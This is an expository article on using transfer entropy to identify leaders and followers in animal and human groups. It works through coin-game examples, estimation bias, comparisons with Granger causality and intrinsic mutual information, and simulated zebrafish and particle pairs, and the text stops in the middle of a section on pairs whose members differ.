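# Detecting leaders and followers in animal and human groups with transfer entropy

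## What transfer entropy measures and what counts as leading

Transfer entropy measures how much the past of one time series helps to predict the next value of another, beyond what the second series' own past already predicts. The physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced it in 2000, and researchers have since applied it to brain recordings, stock prices, the weather and social media. Animal behaviour researchers adopted it because cameras and satellite tags now record the path of every fish in a tank or every bird in a flock, but positions alone do not show who is following whom. If one animal's turns regularly help to predict another's a moment later, and the reverse does not hold, the first animal may be leading.

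Checking that inference requires knowing independently who the leader is. The programmer of a simulation knows this, as does an experimenter who steers a robot among live fish, but with most field data nobody does. The check also requires understanding what transfer entropy measures and deciding what "leader" means in the group being studied.

### Entropy, conditioning and direction

Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable's value, and its usual unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right, and a coin with two heads has none. For a variable that takes each value i with probability p(i), the formula is

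H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is the same in both directions, so it cannot show who leads. Time-delayed mutual information tries to fix this by shifting one series in time, so that one individual's present is compared with another's future. *Measuring Information Transfer* (Schreiber, 2000) describes this fix as somewhat ad hoc. Two series with a common history or a common input share information at many delays, even when none passes between them.

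His own solution was to condition on the target's past. Call the individual whose past serves for the prediction the source, and the individual whose next state one tries to predict the target. Transfer entropy is then

T(source → target) = I(target's next state ; source's past | target's past)

where I stands for mutual information and the vertical bar means "once one already knows". Written as a difference of two uncertainties, it is

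T(source → target) = H(target's next state | target's past) − H(target's next state | target's past and source's past)

Despite its name, transfer entropy is a conditional mutual information, not an entropy, as the review *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) points out. It is zero exactly when the source's past does not change the probabilities of the target's next state, given the target's own past. It is an average over the whole record and cannot be negative, but a local version, from *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems* (2008), has a value at each moment and can be negative.

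To identify leaders, analysts usually calculate net transfer entropy, which is the transfer entropy from A to B minus that from B to A. Most interpret a positive value as "A leads B". Net transfer entropy can't distinguish two dancers who respond to each other equally strongly from two strangers on opposite sides of a city, because it is near zero for both pairs. It therefore helps to look at both directions before taking the difference.

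### A leader who flips a coin

Suppose a leader flips a fair coin at every step and shows the result. One step later, a follower shows the same face 90% of the time and the opposite face 10% of the time. Someone who knows only the follower's past can't predict its next face better than chance, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Someone who also knows the leader's present face can predict it correctly 90% of the time, which reduces the uncertainty to 0.469 bits. Transfer entropy from leader to follower is the difference, 0.531 bits. Transfer entropy from follower to leader is zero because each of the leader's flips is independent of the follower's history.

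The correlation between the two at the same moment is also zero, because the follower shows the result of an earlier flip by the leader. An analyst who compared them moment by moment would conclude that they were unrelated.

Barnett and Bossomaier (2012), in *Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio*, worked out a general form of this game. Their follower copies with probability θ and otherwise flips a coin of its own, and the transfer entropy comes to

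T = ½(1 + θ) log₂(1 + θ) + ½(1 − θ) log₂(1 − θ)

With θ = 0.8 the two agree 90% of the time and the formula gives 0.531 bits again. The value drops quickly as copying becomes less accurate, to 0.119 bits at 70% agreement and 0.029 bits at 60%. A small value in real data therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an animal ignores its neighbour.

Unlike coins, animals mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, and this changes the values. The table keeps the same kind of follower and varies the leader. All values except the correlation are in bits, and each calculation uses one step of history.

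| Leader and follower | Transfer entropy, leader to follower | Transfer entropy, follower to leader | Delayed mutual information, leader to follower | Delayed mutual information, follower to leader | Correlation at the same moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader flips a fair coin; follower copies 90% of the time | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| Leader repeats the last state 90% of the time; follower copies 90% of the time | 0.333 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.198 | 0.64 |
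| Leader alternates strictly; follower always copies | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

When the leader is persistent, delayed mutual information from follower to leader is positive, even though the follower has no effect on the leader. Transfer entropy in that direction is zero, as it should be. But transfer entropy from leader to follower falls from 0.531 to 0.333 bits under the same copying rule, because the follower's own past now predicts part of what the leader's past predicts.

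The alternating leader is the extreme case. Schreiber found the same behaviour in a simulated row of simple chaotic equations, each of which depended only on itself and on its neighbour to one side. At one coupling strength, the row settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps. Mutual information was 1 bit and transfer entropy was zero. Schreiber considered zero correct because the system was producing no new information to pass on. But this is a problem for detecting leaders, since transfer entropy is zero even though the follower in the table copies every move. An animal that holds a steady course with the rest of the group behind it will be hard to identify as the leader for the same reason.

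### What the analyst has to choose

The transfer entropy formula does not specify which behaviour to measure. For moving animals, researchers usually choose heading, turn rate or speed, and these can identify different leaders. *Disentangling influence over group speed and direction reveals multiple patterns of influence*, a study of five wild meerkat groups with satellite tags, found that an individual's influence over the group's direction correlated with its influence over the group's speed but also differed from it substantially. How a variable is coded also matters. *Model-free information-theoretic approach to infer leadership in pairs of zebrafish* (Butail, Mwaffo and Porfiri, 2016) used the sine of each fish's heading, which keeps the values between −1 and 1 and avoids a jump where 360 degrees meets zero. However, this gives different headings, such as 30 and 150 degrees, the same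 value.

Transfer entropy also depends on the sampling interval. If samples are too close together, hardly anything changes between them and the target's own past predicts nearly everything. If they are too far apart, the response is over before the next sample. In the coin game, recording only every second step gives a transfer entropy of zero instead of 0.531 bits, because the flip that the follower copies always falls between two recorded steps. Butail and colleagues tried a range of intervals and chose 0.2 seconds, beyond which the uncertainty about a fish's next heading, given its last one, stopped growing appreciably.

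The lag, the assumed delay between the source's behaviour and the target's response, raises a similar problem. *Anatomy of Leadership in Collective Behaviour* (Garland, Berdahl and colleagues, 2018) notes that with too long a lag every individual seems to have a similar, random influence on the others, while too short a lag misses responses that take time. The length of the averaging window also matters. *Inferring social influence in animal groups across multiple timescales* (Sridhar, Davidson and colleagues, 2023) re-analysed tracks of golden shiners, a schooling fish, and of homing pigeons with windows of 7, 15, 30 and 60 seconds. The study used lagged correlation, not transfer entropy, but both methods require choosing a window.

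In the shiners, the relative position of two fish distinguished moments of leading from moments of following with 57% accuracy using a 7-second window and 69% using a 60-second window, against 50% for guessing. Speed and acceleration helped little at any window. In the pigeons, speed and acceleration overtook position at 60 seconds, with 66% accuracy against 64%. Influence also looked more unequal over longer windows in both species. Two teams analysing the same flock with different windows could therefore reach different conclusions about what makes a leader.

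History length is the number of past steps used in the prediction, and the analyst sets it separately for source and target. Too short a history for the target can make a follower look influential. For example, a leader might mostly repeat its move from two steps ago, while a follower copies the leader after one step, both with 90% reliability. The follower's present state then usually matches the move the leader is about to repeat. With one step of target history, transfer entropy from follower to leader is 0.320 bits, all of it spurious. With two steps, it is zero. Longer histories reduce this risk but need far more data.

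Last, the analyst has to estimate probabilities from a finite record. The simplest way is to sort the values into bins and count them. Schreiber thought fixed bins suitable only where data are easy to produce. For measured series he preferred a kernel estimate, which counts how many other moments in the record lie within a distance r of the present one. He applied this to the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient with sleep apnoea. Over a wide range of r, transfer entropy was larger from heart to breath than from breath to heart, while delayed mutual information was almost the same in both directions. At small r both transfer entropies fell to zero because too few moments lay that close together.

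Nearest-neighbour methods fix the number of neighbours and let the distance vary, so the analyst must still choose that number. *On the Practical Estimation and Interpretation of Rényi Transfer Entropy* (2026), which covers a generalised form of transfer entropy, reports that memory lengths and neighbour counts that had worked before became unreliable once the source almost determined the target, and that both had to be increased.

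Butail and colleagues tried bin widths from 0.03 to 0.40 and kept the one that best separated simulated pairs with a leader from those without. This is sensible for a simulation, but a field biologist cannot do the same because it requires knowing beforehand which pairs have a leader.

### Short records and surrogate data

Transfer entropy estimates from short records are too high. If two people flip coins independently for 100 steps, the true transfer entropy between them is zero. But if the analyst uses three steps of history for each person, there are 64 possible combined histories, so each occurs only once or twice on average. When a history occurs only once, the flip that followed it looks perfectly predictable. These chance patterns do not average out, because the usual estimate cannot fall below zero.

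Kirkley (2025), in *Transfer entropy for finite data*, derived the approximate size of the error for two unrelated series. With C possible states in each series, k steps of source history, l steps of target history and N usable time steps, the average estimate is

Cˡ (Cᵏ − 1)(C − 1) / 2N

in nats, a unit of about 1.44 bits. For coins with one step of history and 100 time steps this is a harmless 0.014 bits. With three steps of history it is about 0.4 bits, which is not far below the 0.531 bits of a follower who really does copy. The approximation gets rough when the table of counts is that sparse, but Kirkley's simulations with the same settings bear it out. There the estimate levelled off at about 0.35 of its maximum with 100 steps and at about 0.05 with 1,000, when it should have been close to zero.

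Barnett and Bossomaier had already derived the same average in a different way. They showed that when the true transfer entropy is zero, 2N times the estimate (in nats) follows, in long records, a chi-squared distribution, which is commonly used to test whether a result could be due to chance. Its degrees of freedom, which set the average, grow exponentially with the history length. They also depend on each individual's number of states, and this affects net transfer entropy. If both individuals have the same number of states, the upward errors in the two directions cancel on average. If the leader's behaviour is divided into four states and the follower's into two, with one step of history, the average error is twice as large from follower to leader as from leader to follower, which biases the net value towards identifying the follower as the leader.

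Analysts commonly guard against chance results with surrogate data, in which they have deliberately destroyed any influence between the series. They can shuffle the time order of the source and recompute transfer entropy many times to see what values arise by chance. They can also pair each animal with a partner from a different trial, which breaks the link but preserves each animal's own rhythm. A value that clearly exceeds the surrogate values counts as significant. Many analysts also subtract the surrogate average from the estimate. In *On the Practical Estimation and Interpretation of Rényi Transfer Entropy*, subtracting the value from a shuffled source brought estimates that had strayed from the theoretical curve back onto it.

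Kirkley objects that the significance threshold in such tests is arbitrary, and that with a fixed threshold more weak links pass as records get longer. He also objects that testing many pairs produces false links. Ten animals make 90 ordered pairs, of which four or five will pass a 5% test by chance. In his example, which uses hourly air-quality readings from 18 stations in Hong Kong, a permutation test at the 5% level found 93 directed links, and a stricter version that corrected for the number of comparisons found 32.

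Kirkley's own measure, reduced transfer entropy, gave 20. It subtracts the information needed to write down the table of joint counts, so it is negative when the source's past provides less information about the target than that. The example shows how much the result depends on the test, but not which test is right, because nobody knows the true network of influence among the stations.

### Lagged correlation and Granger causality

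An older way to find leaders is to shift one animal's track in time against the other's and look for the delay at which their directions match best. If B's direction best matches A's direction half a second earlier, A leads. Sridhar and colleagues chose this method because it is simple and assumes nothing about how the animals interact. Butail and colleagues object that it captures only linear relations, is sensitive to noise, and works poorly when the delay varies as the animals change speed.

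Transfer entropy can detect a dependence that correlation misses. In a variant of the coin game, the follower copies the leader's face when its own present face is heads and shows the opposite when it is tails. Lagged correlation and delayed mutual information are both zero at every delay, but transfer entropy is one bit. In Schreiber's chaotic equations, a less artificial case, transfer entropy rose with coupling strength while delayed mutual information stayed at zero in both directions. Researchers disagree about whether to credit the source with an effect that also depends on the follower's own state. *Modes of information flow in collective cohesion* (Sattari, Basak and colleagues, 2021) uses intrinsic mutual information to exclude such effects.

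Granger causality, which comes from econometrics, is much more closely related to transfer entropy. The analyst fits one linear equation that predicts the target's next value from the target's own past, and a second that also includes the source's past. Granger causality is the logarithm of the ratio of the first equation's error variance to the second's. Barnett, Barrett and Seth proved in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (2009) that when all the variables jointly follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, Granger causality is exactly twice the transfer entropy in nats.

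A stationary Gaussian process of this kind is linear, so the usual argument for transfer entropy, that it is sensitive to nonlinear effects, does not apply. Granger causality is more convenient here because it needs no bins and its behaviour in large samples is well understood, whereas binned estimates of transfer entropy often fail to converge to the correct value. The case for transfer entropy in animal groups therefore depends on animals responding to each other in nonlinear ways. This is plausible for animals that ignore a neighbour at one distance and dodge it at another, but researchers can check it in the data instead of assuming it.

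Both measures share the weakness that the persistent leader in the coin game brought out. Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, worked out its exact size for linear systems. They start from the response of the target, one step later, to a typical fluctuation of the source, relative to the noise. Call this F. In a system of two variables, the corresponding Granger measure is

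F × (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between source and target at the same moment. Gaussian transfer entropy shrinks along with it. If two birds' headings correlate at 0.9, the Granger measure keeps only 19% of the response. Conditioning on more variables can only make the loss larger. In brain scans of ten people, divided into 80 regions, the measure fell 39% below the response when Cattafesta and colleagues conditioned on the target alone, and 73% below it when they conditioned on all the other regions as well.

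In a school of fish that swims in tight formation, ρ is high, so low transfer entropy is weak evidence that the fish do not influence one another. The response F does not solve this problem by itself, because with real data the analyst has to estimate it from a fitted model, which may omit an important variable.

### Who counts as the leader

Even a perfect estimate of transfer entropy does not settle whether the source should be called a leader, because researchers use the word for different things. Work on animal groups has used it both for the individual that sets off first and for the one that travels at the front, or at the rear, once the group is moving, according to the introduction to *Coordination during group departures and progressions in the tolerant multi-level society*, a study of wild Guinea baboons.

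Being in front is easy to measure and often accompanies influence, but an animal can have one without the other. In the meerkat groups, influential individuals tended to spend more time at the front. However, a sheepdog controls the flock from behind, and an animal may be in front only because it swims faster than the others.

Moving first is closer to what transfer entropy detects, since a change in one animal precedes a change in another. But moving first is only part of what leaders do. In mixed hunting groups of octopus and reef fish, which researchers tracked individually in three dimensions, an animal can also influence others by refusing to move.

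*Multidimensional social influence drives leadership and composition-dependent success in octopus–fish hunting groups* distinguishes animals that start a movement others follow from animals that hold others back by staying put. An animal that never moves has no entropy in its movement, so its transfer entropy to every other animal must be zero, even if it is holding the whole group back.

Sattari and colleagues describe a common definition of a leader as the individual that influences others more than they influence it. Net transfer entropy fits this definition best. Others define the leader as whoever has the information or the goal. In *Leadership in Moving Human Groups* (2014), Boos, Pritz and colleagues had people move markers across a virtual playing field, paid them for reaching goals, and told only a minority where a particular goal was. The informed minority could lead the majority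 there even though players could see only each other's movements. But a person who knows the goal may well head straight for it, and a straight course is easy to predict from its own past and adds little to the prediction of anyone else's.

Garland and colleagues argue that no single definition of leadership is enough. They describe it broadly as an asymmetric potential to affect the paths of others in the group, and classify it by the source of the asymmetry. Structural leaders have influence because of how the society is organized, such as a dominance order or the tie between mother and calf. Informed leaders have influence because they know something, such as the way to food or that a predator is approaching. Some informed leaders are also target-driven, meaning that they deliberately steer the group to a particular state it would not reach without them, as a sheepdog does. Emergent leaders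 have neither rank nor knowledge, and influence others only because of how the animals interact, for instance because each one attends mostly to those ahead of it.

Any of these kinds of leadership can come from one animal or many, last for seconds or for a whole migration, and reach one follower or the entire herd. The kinds can also mix, as they do in migrating caribou. Older animals may guide the long route while pregnant or nursing females pull the herd towards better grazing along the way. A calf follows its mother closely, while a male in the rut may ignore her. Who leads therefore depends on the period studied and on whose movements are being explained.

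Movement tracks do not reveal every leader. Animals may start a departure by calling, gesturing or standing up, none of which a satellite tag records. Garland and colleagues warn that if the lowest-ranking animals react first to such a signal, they will look like the leaders.

Garland and colleagues also describe a simulated group in which animals influence others they do not lead. Each animal follows at most one other, so the true order of leadership is a simple chain, but every animal also swerves to avoid colliding with any other. According to them, transfer entropy would then show every animal leading every other, because each swerve helps to predict another animal's next move. To recover the chain, an analyst has to separate following from collision avoidance before computing transfer entropy.

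### Prediction and causal effect

Transfer entropy measures prediction, so it can be positive between two individuals who don't influence each other but respond to the same thing. Schreiber noted this possibility for his sleeping patient, whose heart and breath could both have been responding to a common trigger. The coin game shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an unrecorded third player flips a fair coin at each step. A copies the flip after one step and B copies it after two, each with 90% reliability. A and B never look at each other, yet transfer entropy is 0.320 bits from A to B and zero from B to A, the same pattern that a leader and a follower would produce. If the third player had been recorded, conditional transfer entropy, which takes the past of further individuals into account, could remove the effect, but no calculation on A and B alone can do so.

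Sattari and colleagues conclude that neither transfer entropy nor delayed mutual information is sufficient to identify a cause. They add that an individual's own earlier history can act as a hidden third variable if the analysis does not go back far enough. Barnett and colleagues say more generally that one can identify a system's causal structure unambiguously only by perturbing it and observing the consequences.

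In the coin games, an experimenter would intervene by setting the leader's coin at random and watching what the other player does one step later. If the follower copies the leader, their coins still agree 90% of the time. If both were copying a hidden third player, agreement drops to 50%, which is chance, even though the data from before the intervention showed a clear positive net transfer entropy.

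## Simulated pairs with a known leader

Butail and colleagues simulated pairs of zebrafish so that they would know which fish led. Live fish may swap roles during a recording, which leaves no fixed leader to check the results against.

### Simulated zebrafish

Zebrafish swim in bursts. A flick of the tail turns the fish sharply, and then it coasts. The model holds each fish's speed constant and describes only its turning. Small random disturbances and occasional sudden jumps change the turn rate, which then drifts back towards a target value. For a fish that ignores its partner the target is zero, which means swimming straight. For a fish that responds to its partner it is

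target turn rate = (1 + cos θ) × (kᵥ v sin φ + kₚ d sin θ)

Here θ is the direction of the partner relative to the fish's heading, φ is the difference between the two headings, v is the fish's speed and d is the distance between the fish. The alignment gain kᵥ sets how strongly a fish turns to match its partner's heading, and the attraction gain kₚ sets how strongly it turns towards its partner. The factor 1 + cos θ is 2 for a partner straight ahead and 0 for one directly behind, so a fish responds mostly to what is in front of it. Butail and colleagues made one fish the leader by setting both of its gains to zero.

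They fitted the model to films of 17 live pairs, using ten minutes from each. After discarding stretches where a fish was close to the wall or swam unusually fast or slowly, they had about 54 minutes left. They then simulated 100 pairs with a leader and 100 leaderless pairs, in which the fish responded to each other with the same gains. Each simulation lasted 120 seconds.

Butail and colleagues tested three methods for detecting whether a pair had a leader and, if so, which fish it was. The methods were net transfer entropy, the time lag at which the two headings correlate best, and event delay, which counts how often one fish turns sharply within 20 milliseconds after the other. For each method, they classified a pair as having a leader if the value exceeded a threshold, and used the sign of the value to identify the leader. In separate simulations, they varied the follower's gains over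 50 combinations to see whether each measure increased with the strength of the influence.

| Method | Accuracy at the best threshold | Accuracy at the worst threshold | Correlation with alignment gain | Correlation with attraction gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net transfer entropy | 87.5% | 53% | 0.561 | 0.251 (not significant) |
| Time lag | 72.5% | 53% | 0.133 (not significant) | −0.106 (not significant) |
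| Event delay | 53.5% | 51% | 0.399 | −0.266 (not significant) |

Half the pairs had no leader, so calling every pair leaderless would score 50%. Transfer entropy did clearly better than that at its best threshold, 0.17 bits, but only slightly better at 0.01 bits. Its 53% accuracy at the lower threshold is about what we would expect if it identified the right leader in nearly every pair that had one, but also reported a leader in nearly every pair without one.

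Butail and colleagues chose first the bin width and then the threshold using the same 200 pairs that they scored, and they did not test these settings on new simulations. The accuracy of 87.5% is therefore probably higher than it would be on new pairs. The other two methods also got their best thresholds, which makes the comparison less one-sided.

The simulated followers were also unusually responsive. For the accuracy test, Butail and colleagues used the largest gains they had found in any live fish, an alignment gain of 31.9 (the average was 12.56) and an attraction gain of 5.72 (the average was 1.29). These maxima came from different fish (the one with the strongest alignment had an attraction gain of zero), so no live fish in the data followed its partner as closely as the simulated followers did.

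Event delay was unlikely to work well in this model. The method depends on a second sharp turn within 20 milliseconds of the first, but a follower's turn rate approaches its target at a rate of about 1.7 per second, so its response to a leader's sharp turn takes roughly half a second to build up. The method's poor score is therefore little evidence of how it would do with animals that startle each other.

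The records were short for the number of bins. A bin width of 0.1 divides the sine of the heading into 20 bins, giving 8,000 possible combinations of the target's next state, its present state and the source's present state. A two-minute record sampled every 0.2 seconds has only 600 time steps. As with short records of coin flips, the transfer entropy in each direction must be much too high. Most of this error cancels in the net value, but chance differences remain and may be why the best threshold was as high as 0.17 bits.

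The correlation of 0.561 means that alignment strength accounted for about 31% of the variation in net transfer entropy. Butail and colleagues conclude that researchers could use net transfer entropy to compare how strongly leaders influence followers in different pairs. That seems optimistic, since all the other characteristics of the fish were fixed in these simulations and would vary between real pairs. Butail and colleagues attribute the weaker result for attraction to their choice to measure headings, which alignment affects directly and attraction affects only through the fish's positions.

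The most important difference from live fish is that the simulated leaders ignored their followers. All 34 fitted fish, in 17 pairs, had a positive alignment gain, so according to the model each one adjusted its heading to its partner's at least a little.

### Transfer entropy from a follower without influence

Sattari and colleagues simulated pairs of particles using a modified Vicsek model, a standard simulation of flocking in which particles move at constant speed and each one repeatedly takes the average heading of its neighbours, plus some random noise. In each pair, the leader's heading affected the follower's next heading, but the follower had no effect on the leader. They varied the noise and the strength of the leader's influence, and ran each simulation for two million steps.

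The simulations also varied whether each particle remembered its own heading. For a particle without memory, a random heading replaced its own in the calculation of its next heading. Transfer entropy from follower to leader was negligible when the leader had no memory, as it should be, but clearly above zero when the leader had memory. Although this value was much smaller than the time-delayed mutual information in the same direction, a researcher who took any positive transfer entropy as a sign of influence would have wrongly concluded that the follower influenced the leader.

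Sattari and colleagues attribute this to the leader's history, which they say acts as a hidden variable. The leader's earlier headings affect both its own later headings and the follower's present one. The follower's present heading therefore contains information about the leader's past that helps predict the leader's future headings.

But this cannot be the whole explanation, because in their own equations the leader's next heading is its present heading plus fresh noise. Given the exact present heading, earlier headings do not help predict the next one, and neither does a follower that has copied them. The true transfer entropy from follower to leader is therefore zero. The length of the record cannot explain the discrepancy either, because Kirkley's approximation puts the upward error at about 0.00005 bits for two million steps.

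Sattari and colleagues grouped headings into six 60-degree bins for the calculation, so it could not distinguish a leader whose heading was in the middle of a bin from one whose heading was about to leave it.

This effect can be large even in a simple example. Suppose a leader faces north, east, south or west. At each step it makes a quarter turn clockwise 90% of the time and otherwise keeps its heading, and the follower copies the leader's heading one step later. If the analyst records all four headings, transfer entropy is 0.469 bits from leader to follower and zero in the other direction. If the analyst instead sorts the same headings into two bins, one for north and east and one for south and west, transfer entropy from follower to leader rises to 0.617 bits.

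The reason is that a leader in the north-and-east bin could be facing north or east. If it is facing north, it will still be in that bin at the next step, and if it is facing east, it will probably leave. The follower shows where the leader was one step earlier. If the follower is in the other bin, the leader has just entered the north-and-east bin and must be facing north. So the leader's past does matter, as Sattari and colleagues say, but only because the bin doesn't show exactly which way the leader is facing now.

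In this example, using two steps of the leader's history instead of one brings the false value back to zero. Net transfer entropy identifies the right leader despite the false value, because the value from leader to follower rises to 0.993 bits. However, a researcher who drew an arrow for every positive value would include a false one from follower to leader.

A model in *Inferring directional interactions in collective dynamics* (De Lellis, Ruiz Marín and Porfiri, 2022) supports this reading. The leader and follower each have only two possible states, so binning loses no information. The leader's next state depends on its present one, yet transfer entropy from follower to leader is exactly zero however strongly the follower copies the leader.

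Sattari and colleagues checked their explanation with another simulation, in which the leader picked a new heading at random at every second step. Intrinsic mutual information from follower to leader, which they hoped would be free of such errors, then fell to zero. They take this as confirmation that the leader's longer history was responsible. The result fits the binning explanation equally well, because whenever the leader is about to keep its heading, it has just picked that heading at random, so the previous heading gives no information about where in the bin the current one lies.

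Some transfer entropy from follower to leader remained in this simulation because of a hidden variable, whether the current step is odd or even. If the two headings roughly agree, the leader kept its heading at the last step and is about to pick a new one. If they disagree, the leader has just picked a new heading and is about to keep it. The follower's heading helps predict the leader's only because it indicates which kind of step this is. Comparing the leader's present heading with its previous one would give the same information, which is another reason to use more than one step of history.

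### Information that needs both individuals

In the clock example, the follower's heading helps prediction only when combined with the leader's heading. Researchers call this synergistic information. The purest case is the exclusive-or rule of computer logic, whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

With heads as 0 and tails as 1, this is the same rule as in the earlier coin game, where the follower copied the leader or did the opposite, depending on its own face. Neither face alone predicts the follower's next face, but the two together determine it. This is why time-delayed mutual information was zero in that game and transfer entropy was one bit.

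Ryan James and colleagues based a general critique of transfer entropy on examples of this kind. As De Lellis and colleagues summarise it, transfer entropy can overestimate information flow, underestimate influence, and produce networks with a misleading structure. A network of arrows between pairs cannot show an effect that depends on two individuals jointly. James also co-authored the particle study, which applies this critique to leaders and followers.

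Sattari and colleagues divide the information into three parts. Intrinsic information comes from the source alone. Shared information is what the source's present and the target's future have in common because of their joint history, and it inflates time-delayed mutual information. Synergistic information requires knowing both individuals at once, and it enters transfer entropy because conditioning on the target's present can create a dependence.

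To isolate the intrinsic part, they use a measure from cryptography called intrinsic mutual information. Imagine two people who have related data and want to agree on a secret key, while an eavesdropper has some related data too. The source's present state and the target's next state play the part of the two people's data, and the target's present state that of the eavesdropper's. The measure is

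intrinsic mutual information = min I(target's next state ; source's present state | recoded version of the target's present state)

The formula takes the minimum over every possible way of recoding the target's present state, including ways that add noise or discard information. Discarding all the information gives time-delayed mutual information, and changing nothing gives transfer entropy, so the result can never exceed either. Sattari and colleagues take the true intrinsic flow to be the rate at which the two people could produce a secret key. Nobody can compute that rate in practice, and intrinsic mutual information is an upper limit on it. They obtain the shared part by subtracting intrinsic mutual information from time-delayed mutual information, and the synergistic part by subtracting it from transfer entropy.

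The simulated particles also showed synergistic information from leader to follower. A follower with memory averages its own heading with the leader's, so the two headings together predict its next heading better than either one alone.

Whether this part should count as the leader's influence depends on the purpose. In the exclusive-or game, intrinsic mutual information from leader to follower is zero because time-delayed mutual information is zero. But if an experimenter changed the leader's state, the follower's next state would always change. Someone using intrinsic mutual information to find out who leads would therefore miss a leader with complete control over what the follower does next. Intrinsic mutual information instead measures how much an observer could learn from the leader alone.

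### Testing intrinsic mutual information on a two-state pair

Sattari and colleagues expected that separating transfer entropy into its parts would classify leaders and followers at least as well as transfer entropy itself, but they left the test to later work. De Lellis, Porfiri and a third colleague ran such a test for intrinsic mutual information. Porfiri had also worked on the zebrafish simulations.

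In the model, the leader switches between two states with a fixed probability at each step. With probability w, the follower copies the leader's last state. Otherwise, it switches with its own fixed probability. The main case has a leader that switches 95% of the time, so it alternates almost regularly, and a follower that switches only 5% of the time when it isn't copying.

They simulated 1,000 pairs for 2,000 steps each at several values of w. To find out what values each measure takes by chance, they ran the model another 1,000 times with no copying, and set each measure's cut-off at the value that 5% of these unconnected pairs exceeded. All three measures detected the true link from leader to follower in every run. Transfer entropy also produced a false link from follower to leader in about 5% of runs, which is the rate the cut-off allows. Intrinsic mutual information did so in about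 48% of runs, and time-delayed mutual information in all of them.

Time-delayed mutual information fails here, as it does with the persistent leader in the coin game, because the follower's state reflects the leader's last move, which helps predict the leader's next one.

Intrinsic mutual information fails because the analyst ends up comparing the chance error of transfer entropy with a cut-off suited to time-delayed mutual information. In this model, intrinsic mutual information nearly always equals the smaller of those two measures. In the unconnected pairs, the smaller was usually time-delayed mutual information, whose chance values were tiny, so the cut-off was only about 0.00016 bits, compared with 0.0023 bits for transfer entropy. Once the follower copies the leader, time-delayed mutual information becomes large in both directions, and transfer entropy becomes the smaller measure from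 follower to leader. Its true value in that direction is zero, but estimates from 2,000 steps scatter upwards, often to well above 0.00016 bits.

The 48% is also largely due to the pair that De Lellis and colleagues chose. When one series alternates and an unrelated one keeps its state, a chance match at one step usually becomes a mismatch at the next, so chance agreement almost cancels out over the record. A standard approximation for unrelated series gives a cut-off of about 0.00015 bits for time-delayed mutual information here, close to the simulated value. If the leader kept its state as steadily as the follower does, the same approximation would give about 0.013 bits, which is above the cut-off for transfer entropy. Most of the false links should disappear with that higher cut-off. Moving animals are more like this steady pair than like a leader that reverses at every step.

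De Lellis and colleagues repeated the test with moving particles, again with a leader that tends to reverse its heading and a follower that tends to keep its own. They ran 100 pairs for each setting and divided the headings into two, three or four bins. The table gives the percentage of runs with an error.

| Strength of copying | Bins | False links, transfer entropy | False links, intrinsic mutual information | Missed links, transfer entropy | Missed links, intrinsic mutual information |
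|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 4% | 28% | 26% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 8% | 3% | 26% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0% | 0% | 19% | 44% |
| 1 | 2 | 1% | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 3 | 2% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With four bins, the false links disappear for both measures, so the difference in the two-state model does not carry over to finer data. Intrinsic mutual information still misses more true links when copying is weak. De Lellis and colleagues stopped at four bins because the computation already took about a hundred hours, whereas Sattari and colleagues had used six.

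De Lellis and colleagues accept that intrinsic mutual information describes the flow of information more precisely, but they object to using it to decide whether a link exists. On this evidence, researchers looking for leaders have little reason to switch to it, although comparing the measures on pairs in which both animals move steadily would be a fairer test than either of these.

### When the follower copies too well

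In the two-state model, transfer entropy grows as the follower copies its leader more faithfully, but only up to a point. With the alternating leader, the formulas of De Lellis and colleagues give 0.22 bits from leader to follower when the follower copies half the time, about 0.35 bits when it copies 85% of the time, and 0.29 bits when it copies every time.

More copying makes the leader's state a better predictor of the follower's next state, which raises transfer entropy. But it also lets the follower's own past predict more of what the leader's past predicts, which lowers transfer entropy, as it did with the predictable leaders in the coin game. When copying is perfect, the follower's past fails to predict only the occasional steps at which the leader doesn't switch. Time-delayed mutual information tends to keep increasing with copying, but it also increases in the wrong direction, from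 follower to leader.

Transfer entropy cannot identify the leader when a pair is completely synchronised. *Causation Entropy Identifies Indirect Influences, Dominance of Neighbors and Anticipatory Couplings* (2015) examined pairs of coupled oscillators, which are systems that fluctuate on their own and also influence each other. When one oscillator drove the other and they were not synchronised, transfer entropy was positive only in the direction of the driving. Once they synchronised, it was zero in both directions, because each oscillator's own past already contained all the information that the other's past could add.

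This problem did not arise in the zebrafish simulations, even at the highest gains, because each simulated fish also turned at random and the follower responded gradually. In real animals, the problem makes a drop in transfer entropy ambiguous, because the follower may have stopped paying attention or may have started to follow almost perfectly. The correlation between the two animals at the same moment helps to distinguish these cases, since it should be low in the first case and high in the second.

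### Pairs whose members differ

The simulated leaders so far ignored their followers completely, so in exact data the true transfer entropy was positive in one direction and zero in the other. As the fitted zebrafish suggest, live animals usually respond to each other, so the leader is the one with the stronger influence. Das and Porfiri (2023) show in *A controlled transfer entropy approach to detect asymmetric interactions in heterogeneous systems* that when influence runs both ways, net transfer entropy can identify the wrong individual as the stronger influence if the two also differ in their own dynamics, meaning how each would behave without the other.

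Net transfer entropy can identify the animal with the weaker influence as the leader. Consider a simulated pair of animals that drift to either side of a common course. At each step, animal A keeps 80% of its last deviation from the course and adds 30% of B's, while animal B keeps none of its own deviation and adds 20% of A's. B's influence on A is therefore one and a half times as strong as A's influence on B. Both animals also get fresh, normally distributed random disturbances of the same average size. Transfer entropy is then 0.096 bits from A to B but only 0.065 bits from B to A, so the net value identifies A as the leader.

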